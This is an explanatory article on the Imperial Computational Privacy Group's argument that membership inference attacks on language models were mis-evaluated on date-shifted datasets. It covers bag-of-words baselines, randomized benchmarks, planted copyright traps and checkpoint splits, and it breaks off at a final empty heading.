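# The Imperial Computational Privacy Group's critique of how membership inference attacks on language models are evaluated

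## Membership inference attacks and how they are tested

A membership inference attack is a method for guessing whether a piece of data was used to train a machine-learning model. When the target is a large language model, which learns to predict text from a corpus, the attacker queries the model about a text and computes a score for how likely that text is to have been in the corpus. Texts in the corpus are called members, and all others are called non-members. In 2024 and 2025, the Computational Privacy Group at Imperial College London argued that many attacks that seemed to work on language models had never been shown to detect membership. Researchers had tested them on members and non-members that differed in date, topic or formatting, so an attack could separate the two groups without detecting anything the model had memorized.

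Privacy is the oldest reason for wanting such a test. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, anyone who can confirm that a record was in the training set learns that the person it describes was a patient. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) consider privacy violated if an attacker reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset, however many others it misses.

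Copyright later became another reason to study these attacks. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (Meeus, Jain and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Imperial group, points to lawsuits by authors, the New York Times and Universal Music, and to developers' growing reluctance to disclose what they train on. Meta, for example, described the training data of its first LLaMA model but withheld the details for LLaMA-2. A reliable attack would let a novelist check, without the developer's help, whether a model was trained on their book. It would also help people who evaluate models, because a model can score well on a benchmark whose questions were in its training data without having the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. The group's later survey, *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey with analysis, traces a shift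 from early studies, which mostly concerned privacy and security, to recent ones, which increasingly concern copyright and benchmark contamination.

### From loss to score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text $x$ of $n$ tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next:

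$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. An attack uses such evidence to give a text $x$ a score $f(x)$, which is higher when membership is more likely, and flags $x$ as a member when $f(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$.

The simplest score is the negative loss, $f(x) = -L(x)$. Its weakness is that some text is easy to predict whether or not it was in the corpus. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a study of OpenAI's GPT-2, gives as examples the numbers from 1 to 100 and the phrase "I love you" repeated.

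A reference-model score corrects for this by using a second language model. If a text has low loss under both models, it is probably just easy to predict; if its loss is low only under the target, memorization is a better explanation. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) write the comparison as a subtraction, which in the convention used here is $f(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L(x)$. A suitable second model is hard to find because its training data should ideally resemble the target's without overlapping it, and developers who all collect from the same web rarely produce such a pair.

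The zlib score replaces the second model with an ordinary file compressor. It divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, $f(x) = -L(x)/\text{zlib}(x)$. Repetitive text compresses to a very small size, so its low loss no longer stands out. In the GPT-2 study, researchers generated text from the model, prompting it with snippets from the internet, and inspected 100 high-ranking samples for each score. Ranking by the model's own probabilities found 39 memorized samples, and ranking with zlib found 67.

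Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced Min-K% Prob, which scores a text by the average log probability of its least probable k% of tokens, with k set to 20. They hypothesized that an unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a training text contains fewer. In an invented example with two ten-token texts, the model gives eight tokens of the first text a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.01, and gives every token of the second about 0.23. Both texts have a loss of about 1.48, so the loss attack cannot separate them. Min-K% Prob averages the log probabilities of the two least likely tokens in each text, which gives −4.6 for the first and −1.48 for the second, so the second looks more like a member.

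These scores are still the usual baselines. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) lists results for perplexity (the exponential of the loss), a reference-model score, Min-K% Prob and its refinement Min-K%++.

### Measuring an attack

Suppose that two members score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a member with a non-member, and the member scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the member scores higher, here 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of members that the attack catches) against the false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) as the threshold moves. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 catches one of the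 two members and flags no non-members. Lowering it to 0.5 wrongly flags one non-member and catches no more members.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no attacker would use. Carlini and colleagues show why averages can mislead with two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and right half the time about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anybody. On an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, the loss attack had an accuracy of 60% but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. Low false positive rates also matter to an author who wants to accuse a developer of copying, because a method that often leads to false accusations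 is of little use even if its average performance is good.

### Two randomized games

These numbers mean little unless one knows where the members and non-members came from. Privacy researchers traditionally specify this with a randomized experiment called a privacy game, in which a challenger trains the model, flips a coin and asks an adversary to guess the result. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) defines several versions.

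In the fixed-record game, the challenger uses the same text in every round. Each round, the challenger draws a fresh training set, trains one model on it and another on the same set plus the text, and flips a coin to choose which model to give the adversary. The adversary must then decide whether that model was trained on the text. Because the text is the same in either case, its wording can't reveal the answer.

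The fixed-model game uses one training set and one model. Each round, the challenger draws one text at random from the training set and another from the population the training set came from, and a coin flip decides which one the adversary receives. Members and non-members do not differ systematically in date, subject or format, so over many rounds an adversary can beat chance only by using the model.

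Both games are practical for small models. *SoK* reports that earlier researchers trained up to 100 models to attack image classifiers and ten to attack small language models. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from its main corpus, is far too expensive to repeat a hundred times for a privacy test. The fixed-model game needs only one training run, but the developer has to set aside random texts beforehand and later publish the split. No such split is available for most widely used models, including GPT-4, Mistral-7B and the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families.

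### Datasets gathered after release

Researchers instead worked backwards from models that already existed. They collected texts that had probably been in the training data, and for comparison they took texts from the same source that were too new to have been there. *SoK* calls these post-hoc datasets, and traces the approach to two papers written at about the same time: the one by Shi and colleagues and the Imperial group's own *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*

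Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. The non-members are 394 pages created after 1 January 2023. The members are 394 random pages from before 2016, which they chose because many later models trained on copies of Wikipedia. They dropped pages with little prose, such as lists and timelines, and cut the texts to lengths of 32, 64, 128 and 256 to report results for each length separately. Min-K% Prob reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the plain loss. The design is attractive because the cutoff date ensures that the non-members really are non-members, but it also makes every non-member newer than every member.

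The same paper used such a dataset to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. Shi and colleagues took 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 first published in 2023, and on excerpts from them Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of 0.88 against a version of GPT-3. They used these books to choose a threshold, then applied it to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. For nearly 90 of those, the method flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data, which the researchers saw as strong evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on them. But if the threshold partly separates old books from new ones, we would expect a high rate among older books whether or not GPT-3 was trained on them.

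The Imperial group worked with whole documents and targeted OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. OpenLLaMA's training set is public, so the group could check that its non-members were not in it. The member books came from PG-19, a collection of 28,752 English books published before 1919 and available from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The non-member books came from 9,542 English books that Project Gutenberg added after 10 February 2019, the latest release date in PG-19. The arXiv papers in the training set ran to February 2023. The group took its member papers from these roughly 1.5 million papers and its non-member papers from those uploaded from March 2023 onwards. For both books and papers, it sampled 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, leaving out documents shorter than 5,000 tokens.

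The group recognized that books Project Gutenberg digitized later might also come from different eras, so a classifier could learn period style instead of membership. It therefore kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910, which gave the two sets of books very similar distributions of publication years. It considered this enough to ensure that the classifier would learn membership.

### The group's result and its retreat from it

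The attack in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* is more complex than the four scores above. It records the probability that OpenLLaMA assigns to each token of a document, adjusts each probability for how common the token is, and summarizes the adjusted values in a histogram. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns from labeled examples which histograms belong to members. Meeus and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers. For books, the attack identified 18.75% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Existing attacks such as loss and zlib, adapted from short passages to whole documents, reached AUCs of at most 0.56 for books and 0.57 for papers.

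Much of the attack's performance came from the adjustment for common tokens. Leaving it out, with the best settings otherwise unchanged, cut the AUC for books by 0.29, to about 0.57. In hindsight this is a warning sign, because how common a token is has nothing to do with what OpenLLaMA memorized. A histogram built from the adjusted values partly describes the document's vocabulary, and a classifier trained on labeled members and non-members will use any difference between them, including vocabulary.

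According to a footnote now in the paper, the results are "technically correct", but recent research indicates that the high performance may come from a distribution shift between the collected members and non-members rather than memorization.

Researchers outside Imperial raised the problem first. In February 2024, Duan and colleagues tested five attacks on members and non-members from a random split, found AUCs below 0.6 in almost every domain, and suggested that the better results on WikiMIA came from the gap in dates. The Imperial group made its case in a June 2024 preprint, *Inherent Challenges of Post-Hoc Membership Inference*. Das and colleagues independently released a preprint with a similar argument the same week. The Imperial group later retitled its preprint *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. The retitled version reviews 22 studies and counts at least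 ten new attacks that other researchers had since evaluated with post-hoc data, the latest in September 2024.

*SoK* has six authors. Matthieu Meeus, Igor Shilov, Marek Rei and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who leads the group, were at Imperial. Shubham Jain was at the company Sense Street, and Manuel Faysse was at CentraleSupélec, part of Université Paris-Saclay. The paper appeared at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in Copenhagen, where it won a best paper award, according to Imperial College London's *Cyber security research continues to excel at Imperial*. The group became the AI Security and Privacy Lab on 17 November 2025, so its newer work appears under that name.

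In *SoK*, Meeus and colleagues argue that an AUC from a post-hoc dataset mixes any trace of memorization with the difference between the member and non-member texts, and that nobody can tell how much each contributes. Rankings of attacks have the same problem, because the top-ranked attack may only be the one most sensitive to dates. The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since they do not claim that language models memorize nothing or that every attack is worthless. Their evidence comes from a classifier that counts words and never queries the model. Their remedies use randomization, or a narrow window around the training cutoff, to make members and non-members alike.

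## Telling members from non-members without the model

In a randomized game, an adversary who never queries the model cannot beat chance. To test whether this held for the post-hoc datasets, Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier to guess membership from the texts alone, then compared its AUC with the published AUCs of attacks on real models.

### Counting words

The classifier represents each text as a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. For each dataset, the group took equal numbers of members and non-members and used 80% of the texts for training. It counted only words found in at least 5% of those texts, which leaves out most names and rare terms. It then fitted a random forest of 500 decision trees to predict membership from these counts. The trees were at most two levels deep, so each applied no more than two tests to a text, such as whether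 "2023" occurs and whether "was" occurs more than once. Each final branch also had to contain at least ten texts, which kept the forest from memorizing individual texts. The group measured the AUC on the remaining 20% and averaged it over five runs.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over those runs and some of the words that contributed most. BookMIA is Shi and colleagues' set of memorized books and books from 2023. ArXivMIA contains abstracts of papers from before and after early 2024, and StackMIAsub contains posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange from before and after early 2023. The attack in the last column is Min-K% Prob for WikiMIA and BookMIA, and the Imperial group's own for the Gutenberg books and arXiv papers.

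| Dataset | Bag-of-words AUC | Telltale words | Published attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, length 32 | 0.988 ± 0.004 | 2014, 2022, 2023 | 0.74 (LLaMA-30B) |
| WikiMIA, length 128 | 0.994 ± 0.003 | 2014, 2022, 2023, was | as above |
| BookMIA | 0.937 ± 0.004 | didn, wasn, hadn, upon | 0.88 |
| Gutenberg, full books | 0.997 ± 0.002 | gutenberg, ebook, online, http | 0.856 |
| Gutenberg, middle 80% | 0.889 ± 0.021 | colored, mediæval, a racial slur | – |
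| arXiv papers | 0.690 ± 0.024 | 2007, 2010, mathcal, prove | 0.678 |
| ArXivMIA | 0.596 ± 0.037 | training, mathbb, github | – |
| StackMIAsub | 0.612 ± 0.004 | magnetic, people, surface | – |

Years are the main clue to membership in WikiMIA. The texts describe events, so they almost always contain a date, and a text that mentions 2023 is very likely a non-member. In BookMIA, the best clues are pieces of contractions such as "didn't", which the group attributes to a difference in formatting between the member and non-member books.

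BookMIA also consists of excerpts, so a classifier trained on one excerpt from a novel might recognize another by its characters' names. Das, Zhang and Tramèr of ETH Zurich tested this with the same kind of classifier in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). When no author appeared in both the training and the test texts, the classifier's AUC on BookMIA fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Some of the separation therefore came from particular authors, but most of it did not.

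The Gutenberg result is the most awkward for the Imperial group, which had matched the publication years of its two sets of books to prevent a shift between them. Project Gutenberg adds standard text to the beginning and end of each book, and the wording of that text has changed over the years. Das and colleagues found, for example, that links to the web version of a book used to end in ".htm" and later ended in ".html". Using only the first 1,000 characters of each book, they identified 55.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 18.75% for the Imperial attack, which had access to the model.

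To cut away the standard text, the Imperial group removed the first and last 10% of every book. The bag-of-words AUC fell only to 0.889, which is still higher than the attack's 0.856 on whole books. The remaining clues were in the books themselves, so more trimming would not remove them. Books that Project Gutenberg released later had less old-fashioned typography and fewer offensive words, although they dated from the same decades as the earlier releases.

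The results in the lower half of the table are less striking. On the arXiv papers, the classifier and the attack are effectively tied. The best clue in those papers was the years in their citations, which abstracts rarely contain, and this may be why ArXivMIA's AUC is lower. The remaining difference between members and non-members in ArXivMIA looks like a change of topic, with "training" and "github" more common in recent work. The abstract of the Imperial paper says that all the datasets suffer from "strong distribution shifts". That description fits WikiMIA and the books much better than ArXivMIA, where the AUC is 0.596 and varied noticeably between runs.

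### What a high baseline proves

A bag-of-words AUC depends only on the dataset. For WikiMIA it would be 0.99 whether the model under attack had memorized every member or had never trained on Wikipedia. A high baseline shows that the texts alone are enough to produce a high score, so nobody can attribute an attack's 0.74 on the same texts to memorization alone. But it can't show that the model memorized nothing.

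It also leaves open whether a particular attack exploits the shift. Das and colleagues write that existing attacks perform "worse than chance" on these datasets, meaning worse than a guess made without the model. As a contest this is somewhat unfair to Min-K% Prob, which learns from no labeled examples, while a bag-of-words classifier trains on hundreds of them. But their simplest test gets around the objection. It extracts every date from a WikiMIA text and guesses "member" if the latest one falls before 2023. This rule involves no training, and it caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. The best published attack, Min-K%++, caught 43.2%. (With training, the bag-of-words classifier caught 94.7%.)

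Finding out what an attack responds to requires running it on texts that the model never trained on. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) did this with Pythia, a family of open models whose public training corpus, the Pile, comes with a validation set that the models did not train on. Maini and colleagues kept the newer half of WikiMIA as non-members and replaced the older half with Wikipedia text from the validation set. Neither half contained any members, yet Min-K% Prob separated them with an AUC of about 0.7, roughly what it scores on WikiMIA itself. When they instead compared Wikipedia text from the Pile's training and validation sets, the AUC was close to 0.5.

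This is the most direct evidence that an attack can get its usual score on WikiMIA when there is no membership to detect. But the swap involved only one attack and one source of text. In the same paper, the attack's AUC on random subsets of the Pile ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, so a single value of 0.7 deserves some caution.

Duan and colleagues varied the time gap between members and non-members. The members were arXiv papers from the Pile, all posted before July 2020, and the non-members came from progressively later months, from August 2020 to June 2023. Over that range, the attack AUC against the largest Pythia model rose from 0.723 to 0.795. Because the model and the members stayed the same, the increase can only have come from the choice of non-members. The effect was larger on Wikipedia, where a reference-model attack had an AUC of 0.579 on a random split and 0.796 when the non-members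 were articles created from August 2023 onwards.

Duan and colleagues also proposed an explanation based on n-gram overlap, the share of a text's runs of $n$ consecutive words that also occur somewhere in the training data. With $n = 7$, the average overlap was above 30% for Wikipedia non-members from the random split and 13.9% for the newer articles. A model tends to predict a text less well when the text shares less wording with the training data, so the newer articles look more like non-members for reasons unrelated to their own absence from the corpus. Overlap does not fully explain the results, because for the arXiv papers it fell only from 22.7% to 20.5% between August 2020 and June 2023, while the attack AUC kept climbing. Duan and colleagues suspect that new research topics and telltale tokens such as dates account for the rest.

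They set each attack's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the newer Wikipedia articles, then applied the same threshold to non-members from the Pile's random split. There it wrongly flagged between 7.5% and 10.3%, depending on the attack. A novelist who used recent books to set the threshold for accusing a developer could likewise make false accusations far more often than expected.

Duan and colleagues could not rebuild the datasets behind the earlier high scores, and they say it is unclear whether the time gap alone explains them. The Imperial group had an advantage because two of the datasets were its own. Its paper also covers text datasets that the others did not test, including ArXivMIA and StackMIAsub.

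### What a low baseline leaves open

A classifier that counts common words misses differences in word order, punctuation and rare terms. Its AUC is therefore a lower bound on how well someone could separate the texts without the model. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that a result near 0.5 does not rule out a shift.

LAION-MI is a dataset of captioned images for testing membership inference attacks on image generators. To avoid a shift between members and non-members, its creators took non-member images with non-English captions, translated the captions into English, and selected a subset in which a classifier had trouble telling members from non-members. Das and colleagues looked at individual characters and found that about 0.3% of the member captions contained a non-breaking space, which the translation program never produces, while none of the non-member captions did. A rule built from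 many short character sequences of this kind identified 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack with access to a model. Two datasets can look alike on average and still differ in a few unusual texts, and those are the texts that matter at a low false positive rate.

Members and non-members can differ detectably even when their dates are only a month apart. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, the month in which OpenAI released GPT-4. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a computer vision conference whose submission deadline fell in that month. Clues that a paper was a member were much weaker. A rule based on them caught 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would catch 1%.

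### Later papers

The final Imperial paper counts ten or more new attacks evaluated on post-hoc datasets. By then, other researchers had also used such datasets to study whether watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's output, protects training data, and to check unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular texts. These studies often treat an attack's failure as a good sign, but it is weak evidence that the training data are any safer if the attack was mostly detecting dates.

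Two benchmarks published in 2026 take the warning into account. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the success of blind methods as a reason for creating *CheckMIABench*, which compares data that a model trained on before a fixed point in its training with data it trained on afterwards, since both come from the same distribution. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows Das and colleagues and reports a bag-of-words AUC within 0.02 of 0.50 for every type of text in its main benchmark.

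Papers that propose new attacks have been slower to change. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on a model's attention patterns, which record how much weight the model gives to each earlier token as it processes a text. It reports AUCs of up to 0.997 on WikiMIA, but its main text includes no model-less baseline. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, reaches 0.988 on texts of the same length. Attention patterns depend on the words in a text, so a classifier trained on labeled WikiMIA examples could use them to infer when the texts were written. It may also pick up other information, since the average AUC of one version of the attack drops from 0.99 on the shortest texts to about 0.95 on texts of length 128, whereas the bag-of-words AUC doesn't drop. The paper also reports average AUCs of up to 0.87 on MIMIR, a benchmark derived from a random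 split, although Meeus and colleagues found that heavy filtering had introduced a shift between members and non-members in one version of MIMIR.

Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, also fit a classifier to WikiMIA, using the probabilities a model assigns to each token given different amounts of preceding text. Across five models, the mean AUC ranged from 0.914 to 0.983, so even the best result is slightly below the AUC obtained from word counts.

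Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem of shifted datasets in *G-Drift MIA* and say that members and non-members should come from the same distribution, but their own test does not ensure this. They turn WikiMIA into questions and answers, add two datasets already in that form, and train the models further on the members. Some of the non-members are questions about events after the model's original training period, which brings back the time gap. Others pair a question with a plausible wrong answer, so a model could separate many of the pairs simply by knowing which answers are true.

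*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* proposes a score that subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from its loss, so that a low loss counts for more when many next tokens were plausible. The mathematical argument for this score assumes that members and non-members are drawn from the same distribution, but the main experiments use WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, where their distributions differ. The paper reports that the score improves average AUC by up to 3.5% over earlier attacks. On these datasets, a gain of that size could come from better detection of memorized text or from greater sensitivity to dates and topics.

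## Tests in which chance decides what is trained on

Meeus and colleagues discuss three ways to let chance decide which texts a large language model trains on, so that an attack cannot reliably beat an AUC of 0.5 without using the model. Researchers can use a random split that the developer made before training, plant random texts in the training data, or fine-tune an existing model on a random subset of new data.

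### Held-out splits

The Pile's held-out texts, which the Pythia and GPT-Neo models did not train on, are a random split of this kind. Their weakness is that the models have still trained on much of their wording, because it also appears in the training set. Duan and colleagues found that 39.3% of the seven-word runs in an average held-out arXiv paper also occur in the training set, and for GitHub code the figure is 76.9%.

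Duan and colleagues tried to sharpen the distinction by discarding non-members that share too much with the training set, and released the result as the benchmark MIMIR. Its light version drops non-members with more than 80% overlap in 13-word runs. The aggressive version drops those with more than 20% overlap in seven-word runs. Meeus and colleagues then applied their word-counting classifier to the original split and to both versions of MIMIR, with these AUCs:

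| Type of text | Random split of the Pile | MIMIR, light | MIMIR, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| Web pages (Pile CC) | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| PubMed Central | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| Hacker News | 0.488 | 0.497 | – |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

The random split works as intended, and so does the lightly filtered version of MIMIR, except on GitHub. The aggressively filtered version also began as a random split, but it is about as compromised as some post-hoc datasets because the filter applies only to non-members. Most code resembles other code, so a strict filter removes the ordinary non-member files and keeps the unusual ones, while the members still include both kinds. A classifier can then use this difference to help distinguish members from non-members without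 using the model.

Wang and colleagues give a simpler example of how one-sided filtering goes wrong. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of a rare document. Deduplication removes one copy if both land in the training set, but keeps both if they land in the test set, because the test set is compared only with the training set. Deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it avoids this problem, but only the developer can do that, and only before training.

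A result on MIMIR therefore means little unless the version is known. This applies to CAMIA, an attack that Chang and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to Meeus and colleagues, its evaluation used a bag-of-words classifier on MIMIR as the baseline. That is good practice, and a clear gain over the baseline on the light version without GitHub would be good evidence of membership detection. On the aggressive version, however, the attack could still be exploiting differences in the texts that word counts miss.

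Meeus and colleagues ran eleven attacks on the light version, excluding GitHub, against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.539. Attacks from 2024, such as Min-K%++, had reportedly beaten older ones but did no better here. Meeus and colleagues conclude that none of the attacks performs significantly better than random guessing.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. Eleven attacks on six types of text give 66 results. Ten of these are more than two standard deviations above 0.5, and chance alone would produce one or two. The ten are not independent, because the attacks all scored the same texts. Five of them come from Hacker News, so one unusual sample of texts could explain several of the high results.

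The reference-model attack is harder to dismiss. It produced three of the ten results, and in a separate test on 50,000 passages from arXiv papers it reached 0.537 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The passages came from only 2,000 papers, so the true uncertainty is larger. But even if the 25 passages from each paper counted as one, 0.537 would be nearly three standard deviations above chance. Duan and colleagues, who used a different reference model, also found that this attack worked better on larger target models. On Wikipedia text, it rose from 0.504 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.579 for the largest. These models probably carry some signal of membership, but it is too weak to show whether any one text was in the training data.

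### When a non-member is almost a member

Overlap also makes it unclear what counts as membership. If reviewers quote a novel's best-known lines all over the web, a model can train on those lines without training on the novel. Meeus and colleagues leave open whether a test should include such cases. A researcher studying memorization would prefer to exclude them, but anyone trying to find out whether a developer used the novel will encounter them.

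Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in member texts and found that existing attacks classified the results as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. The attacks were right by the literal definition of membership. But a patient whose medical record was in the training data would get little reassurance from an attack that fails once someone changes a few words.

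*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment by the Imperial group on how near-copies affect memorization. The group fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, each on a random half of a set of 1,500 question-answer pairs. For 100 of the questions, the set contained the original answer and four variants, each with one token replaced. The other 1,000 pairs were unique. The group then measured each pair's self-influence, which is how much lower the average loss on that pair is for models trained on it than for the other models.

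Average self-influence was 1.41 for unique entries and 0.50 for those with near-copies. A model that had not trained on one version of an answer had usually trained on some of the others, so adding the missing version changed little. But when the researchers gave the models the questions, the generated answers scored about five times higher on a standard measure of similarity to the originals for entries with near-copies. A membership test on the exact wording could therefore be weak for the texts that a model reproduces best.

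This is compatible with the group's earlier finding that near-copies make a text easier to detect, because the effect depends on whether the near-copies are in the training data only when the text is. If so, they strengthen the text's trace, but near-copies that are present either way hide the difference the attack relies on.

### Splitting at a checkpoint

*CheckMIABench*, which Wang and colleagues presented in July 2026, avoids the filtering problem by using the order of training. Developers shuffle the training data and feed it to the model in batches. Some publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the texts already used are members and the texts still to come are non-members, so the shuffle makes the split random. Any deduplication took place before the shuffle, so it affected both groups equally.

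For Pythia, Wang and colleagues took the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the first pass through the training data ended at about step 98,500. They sampled 1,000 members from the data used before that checkpoint and 1,000 non-members from the data remaining in the pass. In a broader check than word counts alone, four kinds of classifier without access to the model, including one built on the language model BERT, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

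Six attacks on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513. None scored significantly above 0.5, which is chance level. On OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the best of five attacks scored 0.521 with a standard error of 0.013, which is also compatible with chance.

These results agree with those on MIMIR, though they do not include the reference-model attack that showed a faint signal there. The design may also make detection somewhat harder, because the members come from all of training up to the checkpoint, and Duan and colleagues found attacks noticeably more successful on texts that the model had trained on recently. The method requires the developer to publish the training data, their exact order and the checkpoints, which the makers of Llama and Qwen do not do.

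### Planted texts

A held-out split tests attacks on texts that the model may have barely memorized. To find out whether an attack can detect memorization at all, researchers need texts that they can show the model a chosen number of times during training. The Imperial group had such texts from its work on copyright traps, which are unique synthetic sequences that an author can hide in a document to detect later whether a model trained on it.

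The group had planted traps in the training data of CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The group generated the traps with Meta's LLaMA-2 7B and repeated them 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The same procedure can generate any number of further sequences, and those never planted serve as non-members. On 500 traps and 500 non-members, the word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.543, with a standard deviation of 0.037.

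Meeus and colleagues compared 14 attacks. The reference-model attack scored 0.542 at 10 repetitions, 0.617 at 100 and 0.704 at 1,000. The next best at 1,000 repetitions was Min-K% Prob with 0.626, followed by plain variants of the loss attack. One newer attack scored higher at 10 repetitions, with 0.578, but fell to 0.464 at 100, so its lead was probably noise. Probe and CON-ReCall, which had done well on post-hoc data, scored below 0.5 on the traps repeated 1,000 times.

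The winning attack had an advantage, however, because its reference model, LLaMA-2 7B, had also generated the traps. The model that generated a text gives an unusually good estimate of how predictable that text is. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected the result, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary text.

The group also describes traps as a possible worst case for privacy. Traps overlap little with other training data, and they are repeated 1,000 times, which is rare for natural passages. They are also less predictable than natural text, which the group had found makes them easier to detect. But they are a worst case only relative to other texts the same model was trained on. In a larger experiment, memorization was much stronger with far fewer copies.

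In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on web text into which they had inserted book passages, invented biographies, benchmark questions and other material. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. Before training, they removed corpus documents that matched any candidate text, including the texts they would not insert. This let them control overlap without treating members and non-members differently, which the MIMIR filter could not do.

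The table gives the AUC of the plain loss attack on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Invented biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
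| MMLU questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The loss attack, which is the simplest, works almost perfectly once a text has appeared often enough, so the poor results on random splits do not mean that such attacks are broken. Min-K%++ did better than the loss attack at low counts, scoring 0.58 on MMLU questions that appeared once and 0.731 on those that appeared four times. But it did worse on the book passages with 256 copies, scoring 0.949 where the loss attack made no errors.

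Model size is a likelier reason than corpus size for why 64 copies were enough here when 1,000 were not enough in CroissantLLM. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorize texts after fewer copies. They also found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace when the corpus was larger, but that can't explain the difference alone, because the traps repeated 1,000 times were more frequent relative to the size of their corpus. Timing also matters, since in models with 1 billion parameters, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training left no measurable trace at the end.

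Meeus and colleagues recommend using two benchmarks together for new attacks on short texts. The lightly filtered version of MIMIR, without GitHub, shows how an attack performs under fairly realistic conditions, and the traps show how it responds to different degrees of memorization. (A summary table in the paper lists the recommended version of MIMIR as keeping the overlapping texts, but in the main text they clearly favor the lightly filtered one.) They also ask researchers always to report a model-less baseline.

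### Fine-tuning on random subsets

Few researchers can pretrain a large language model, but many can fine-tune one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They can pick the members at random, vary the number of passes through the data, and repeat the experiment as often as their resources allow. The near-copy experiment used 1,000 models, each fine-tuned on a random half of the entries, so the group could compare models that had trained on a given text with models that had not.

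Meeus and colleagues see this as an affordable way to compare attacks that researchers have so far ranked on flawed data. It is also a realistic privacy test, because companies often adapt general models to medical or legal text, and these smaller datasets are more likely to contain sensitive information.

It is hard to draw conclusions about pretraining from these tests. Developers usually pass through a pretraining corpus about once, but Duan and colleagues note that earlier successful attacks often targeted models trained for more than ten passes. They attacked models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes on parts of C4, a corpus of web text, and found that attack performance rose roughly in line with the number of passes. A high AUC on a heavily fine-tuned model may therefore be a poor guide to how well an attack would detect a text used once in pretraining.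 Meeus and colleagues consider it an open question whether the ranking of attacks carries over.

### Attacks with many reference models

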